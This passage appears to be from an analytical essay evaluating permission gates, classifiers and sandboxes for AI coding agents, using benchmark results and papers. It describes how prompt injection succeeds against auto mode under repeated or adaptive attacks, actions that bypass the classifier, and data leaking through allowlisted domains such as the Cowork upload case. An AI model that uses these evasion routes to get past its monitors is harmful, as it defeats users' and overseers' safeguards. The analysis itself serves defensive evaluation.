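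If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 9.5%, above the 5% to 6% that Anthropic reports. Repetition alone could therefore account for the whole increase. Presumably a few scenarios were vulnerable and the others resisted all 100 attempts.

An older model shows the same pattern more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark at three numbers of attempts:

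| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | Reported success | Success expected from independent repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Opus 4.7 does far better than this. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7 because Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases, and their scores no longer showed meaningful differences between them.

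Its replacement, also by Gray Swan, reuses attacks from public competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds against Fable 5.1 about 1% of the time. The published results leave out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because those models typically do worse. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that all the published scores are for models nobody had yet tailored the attacks to.

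Another Gray Swan tool, Shade, gives a more direct view of what a better attacker can do. Shade is an automated attacker that learns from its results. Gray Swan trains it on the same 40 coding scenarios that it uses for the test, and the attacker then gets 200 attempts at each. In September, Anthropic published results for the existing version of Shade and for a stronger one with longer training on more varied attacks:

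| Model (with reasoning) | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Both halves of the table use the same model and scenarios, but the stronger attacker raises the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to 91%. Anyone who read only the older figures would badly overestimate how well Opus 5 resists injection. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

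The value of the probes also depends on the model. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate by about 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resists most of the attacks without probes, and the probes apparently fail to stop most of those that still fool it. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests would hide this overlap.

The coding test didn't include auto mode's action classifier, so it doesn't show how often the stronger attacker would beat the full system. The classifier would probably stop many of the remaining attacks, but it would need a very low miss rate to stop a persistent attacker. If it missed 7% of the harmful calls, as it did in Apollo's pilot, about 1.3% of attempts against Opus 5 would succeed, or two or three in every 200. The 7% comes from different attacks, so this only illustrates how a low success rate per attempt adds up over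 many attempts.

Anthropic considers Shade's advantages unrealistic because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Both points are reasonable, and the 91% success rate does not predict what users will experience. But the stress test shows that the low success rates in the other tests depend heavily on how much effort went into the attacks. Anthropic has not yet published a comparable stress test of the classifier.

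### A test from outside

The software developer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic's August article by asking for more independent confirmation. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wasn't convinced that it had solved prompt injection.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, with only five runs for each of three variants, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger said Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed, as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and not a security guarantee.

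Rehberger's attack succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 96% (Wilson method). Even the low end is far above the 0.4% and 4% bounds from the Trajectory Labs test. The results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a collection of existing attacks worked, while Rehberger measured how reliably an attack works after someone has developed it for this particular system. A maintainer whose agent reads a public issue tracker has to worry about both kinds of attack, because she can't control who posts there.

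## What a check on single actions cannot catch

Rehberger designed an attack for one particular gate, but gates also miss harmful actions that weren't designed to evade them. Some actions never reach the gate, and others are harmful only in combination. A command can have effects that its text doesn't show, and data can leave through a channel that has to stay open.

### Actions that never reach the gate

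*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode as a whole, including the edits to project files that skip the classifier. It introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues later reused. Its 128 prompts make the goal clear but leave something else unspecified, such as which items the agent may touch or how much damage a mistake could do.

Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and the researchers compared each one with an answer key. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of all 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to project files that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Only one set of whole numbers fits these percentages:

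| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it judged and 32% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling the two apart. The exemption for project edits made the result worse but wasn't the main problem. If the classifier had also judged the other 51 dangerous actions and caught 30% of them, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

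The exemption probably matters less in ordinary work than it did here. When the usual command-line tool for a job wasn't available, agents edited the files that record the system's state instead. The effect was largest in tasks that involved cleaning up stored files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. With a working tool, the agent would presumably have run a shell command, which the classifier reviews.

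Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and don't consider the two figures contradictory. Anthropic measured the classifier alone, on mistakes from real sessions, so it is fairer to compare its 17% with the 70.3%. AmPermBench's vague requests also make both kinds of error more likely. Because auto mode's miss rate depends on the workload, someone who habitually gives an agent vague instructions about shared systems should probably expect a rate well above 17%.

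The newer version of the classifier that Yang and colleagues tested missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions on the same prompts. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 35% to 72% (Wilson method), so the classifier may not have improved. The number of out-of-scope actions reaching it changed more, falling from 91 in the earlier test to 24. Newer agents may propose fewer such actions, although the two test environments also differed.

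Codex leaves far more actions unreviewed, more than nine in ten in OpenAI's snapshot, because they stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the rest of the machine, but the project is inside it. An agent could delete the maintainer's unsaved work or weaken a security check in her code without review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could also act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't operate.

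### Steps that are harmless one at a time

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that involved no attacker and in which the user asked for every step. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The agent copies the file and then pushes the project with Git, which publishes a private access key contained in the file. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

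Neither the copy nor the push looks wrong by itself. To catch the leak, a gate would need a record that the original file contains a key, that the new project has a copy of that file, and that the push will upload the copy where others can read it. Auto mode's classifier receives both commands and can check whether the repository is public, but it doesn't receive the file's contents. Codex's reviewer can read tool outputs, but a copy command normally prints nothing, so the key would appear in the transcript only if the agent had also opened the file. Information-flow labels would follow the key from one project to the other if someone had labelled the original file private.

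A fixed sandbox doesn't solve this either, because it has to allow GitHub connections for every push or for none. When Adam and colleagues replayed the session in a fixed sandbox, the key leaked. Their own prototype sets new limits before each tool call, so it could hide the one sensitive file and let the agent publish the rest of the project. It also allowed the push when the file held nothing sensitive. But the prototype relies on something else to supply a correct policy for each call, including which data is sensitive, and producing that policy is much of the difficulty. The researchers tested only three scenarios.

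*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a gate improves by working out what earlier steps have done. In one example, an agent sends a draft marketing campaign to an outside platform, which is routine unless an earlier step put internal pricing into the draft. The benchmark contains 100 such violations, each paired with a harmless sequence that ends in the same action.

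A reviewer model that read only the final action and the company's policy detected 9% of the violations. The same model detected 96% when it also received the earlier steps and the company's records and had to reconstruct the state of the work before deciding. It allowed 94% of the harmless sequences. Four other models produced similar results.

The 9% was low by design, because the researchers kept only violations that no single action revealed. It isn't an estimate for auto mode, whose classifier also reads the user's messages and most earlier calls. The 96% is more informative, but the reviewer had approval records and labels for sensitive data, which a coding agent's gate often lacks. Access to the history alone was not enough. A set of rules that checked all the earlier steps, but not their combined effect, still left 92% of the violations in place.

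More context also helps little if the gate doesn't have the rule it is supposed to apply. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models, using a common checking procedure. With the original vague requests, adding tool outputs left the miss rate about the same, going from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated their limits, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because often only the earlier listing shows who owns a job.

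Actions by different agents can also add up. Suppose two agents share a budget of $1,000, and each asks to spend $600. If a gate checks both requests before either payment goes through, each request will fit the budget on its own, and the agents will overspend by $200. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this "stale authorization", because the system acts on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. Human approval has the same problem, and a person who takes an hour to answer leaves more time for the facts to change. The system can check the budget again at the moment of payment, or reserve the money when it approves the request. Both fixes require tracking the budget across all the agents, which a gate that checks one request at a time doesn't do.

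### Effects that the command's text doesn't show

Many software projects have a "clean" command that deletes old build files, but a file in the project determines what the command actually deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command removes only build files in one workspace but removes the source code and its history in another. A gate that reads the request and the command receives identical text in both cases.

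Auto mode's classifier can't check the contents of any script that was already in the project, because it receives only the text of scripts the agent wrote during the session.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, prove that no decision rule can overcome this. Suppose two situations give a gate exactly the same input, but one command is dangerous and the other is harmless. The gate must then block both with the same probability, *r*. It misses the dangerous command with probability 1 − *r* and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability *r*, so

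P(miss) + P(false alarm) = (1 − *r*) + *r* = 1

A stricter gate only exchanges misses for false alarms. To reduce both, it needs information that differs between the two situations.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did hidden damage. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard, a specialized gate, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe versions. Its miss rate (91.2%) and false-alarm rate (8.8%) therefore added up to 100%, as the proof predicts for a gate that can't distinguish the cases.

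Their own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. A reviewer model then reads a short summary of the effects, such as which files changed. If the reviewer approves, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

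| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same reviewer, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the reviewer could not observe the effects of actions, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the matching safe cases. Predicting the effects prevented more harm but left the false alarms unchanged. Observing them kept harm low and nearly eliminated the false alarms.

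In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's summary showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration itself.

The auto mode figures come from tests that ran both the agent and the classifier on other companies' models, so they may not match what Claude Code's users get. The tasks were also designed to hide the damage. On SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of dangers, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%, a much smaller gain.

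Caper works only for effects it can undo. It can restore files in a container, but it can't take back a sent message or restore a deleted record on someone else's server, so it turns off the network. It also observes only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time. Wu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

Some of the information missing from an approval record can be found without running the command. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the approved commands did. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network. General knowledge of what such commands do reduced this to 17, and the project's configuration reduced it to 13. Most of the 111 records came from purpose-built tests. In 11 runs of real public projects, the corresponding counts were 10, 2 and 0.

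Information about omitted effects is hard to use well because some of those effects are expected, such as the files that installing a package normally writes. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to the approval record, their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. That many extra prompts would soon bring back approval fatigue.

### Channels that have to stay open

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine whose network filter allows only listed domains. The list has to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. Anthropic says an outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list.

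Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function the domain offers. As a fix, software inside the virtual machine now checks requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the credential for the user's session. This check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software.

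Anthropic writes that its model-based defences couldn't help because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. This seems slightly overstated, since sending a user's files to an unfamiliar account is unusual. But to recognise that, a reviewer would need to know which accounts belong to the user. A gate that only compares destinations with a trusted list has the same weakness as the network filter.

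The repair covers one service, but many other sites that an agent needs also accept uploads or posts. Adam and colleagues point out that an agent with private data could safely read a social media post but perhaps not write one, and a domain filter can't allow one and block the other. Claude Code's built-in filter checks the requested host name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic's documentation suggests a custom proxy for stricter rules. Anthropic also warns developers that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain may be able to leak data through that domain.

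### What sandboxes and withheld credentials add

A sandbox limits what a command can do, whether or not a gate has reviewed it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox restricts both file and network access, and that either restriction would be weak alone. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

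The operating system applies these limits to every program that a command starts, so they also restrict effects that the command's text doesn't show. If the maintainer's agent tries to upload her configuration file to the stranger's address, the connection fails unless that address is on the list, even if the gate approved the call. A sandbox can also save time by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use, because commands inside it could run without the user's approval.

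Withholding credentials helps even when the agent can reach the network. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox never contains the developer's real GitHub credential, so a hijacked agent can't leak it. The agent uses a limited credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each Git operation before adding the real one. The proxy makes sure, for example, that a push goes to the right branch. But the push in the Brown University example might still pass, since it could go to the right branch with a secret among the files.

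Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI advises users to make small changes to the sandbox, such as adding one scratch folder, so that it covers their common safe tasks and the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving routine exceptions.

A sandbox can also make the agent less useful. In one of the Brown University tests, the fixed sandbox blocked a change that the user had requested to a shell startup file. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only code execution inside. The agent can now help diagnose a failure, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

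Isolation also hides the agent's activity from security teams. Companies often run monitoring software on employees' computers, but it can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Users may also overestimate what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools, hooks and connected tool servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine isolates those too. Even then, an agent with some network access can leak anything it can read, and an agent allowed to edit the project can damage it.

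The limits can also contain mistakes. In Anthropic's experience, standard isolation software worked, but the network filter that the company had built itself failed.

### What the vendors promise

Neither company presents its gate as a guarantee. OpenAI's manual describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide one. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it. Codex keeps its sandbox on during Auto-review. In Claude Code, users turn the sandbox on with a separate command, according to the article that introduced it. Someone who accepts auto mode as the default may therefore have the gate without the sandbox.

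Both companies reply that the realistic alternative is often worse. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In the August tests, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier can still be much safer than no guardrails.

This is a good argument for replacing routine prompts with a gate. A person who approves commands one at a time faces most of the same limits, since the prompt doesn't show a command's hidden effects either. The maintainer might remember that a file she copied an hour ago contains a key, but only if she is still paying attention. It isn't an argument against a sandbox, however, because a user can have both a gate and a sandbox.

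The comparison also assumes the same amount of work under both methods, but a gate changes how much work people hand over. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because agents can run for hours without interruption, and reports that business users who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests. If a gate halved the share of actions that cause harm but people let their agents take three times as many actions, total harm would rise by half. The August tests compared single commands and flagged sessions, so they can't show whether increased use is offsetting the gate's benefit.
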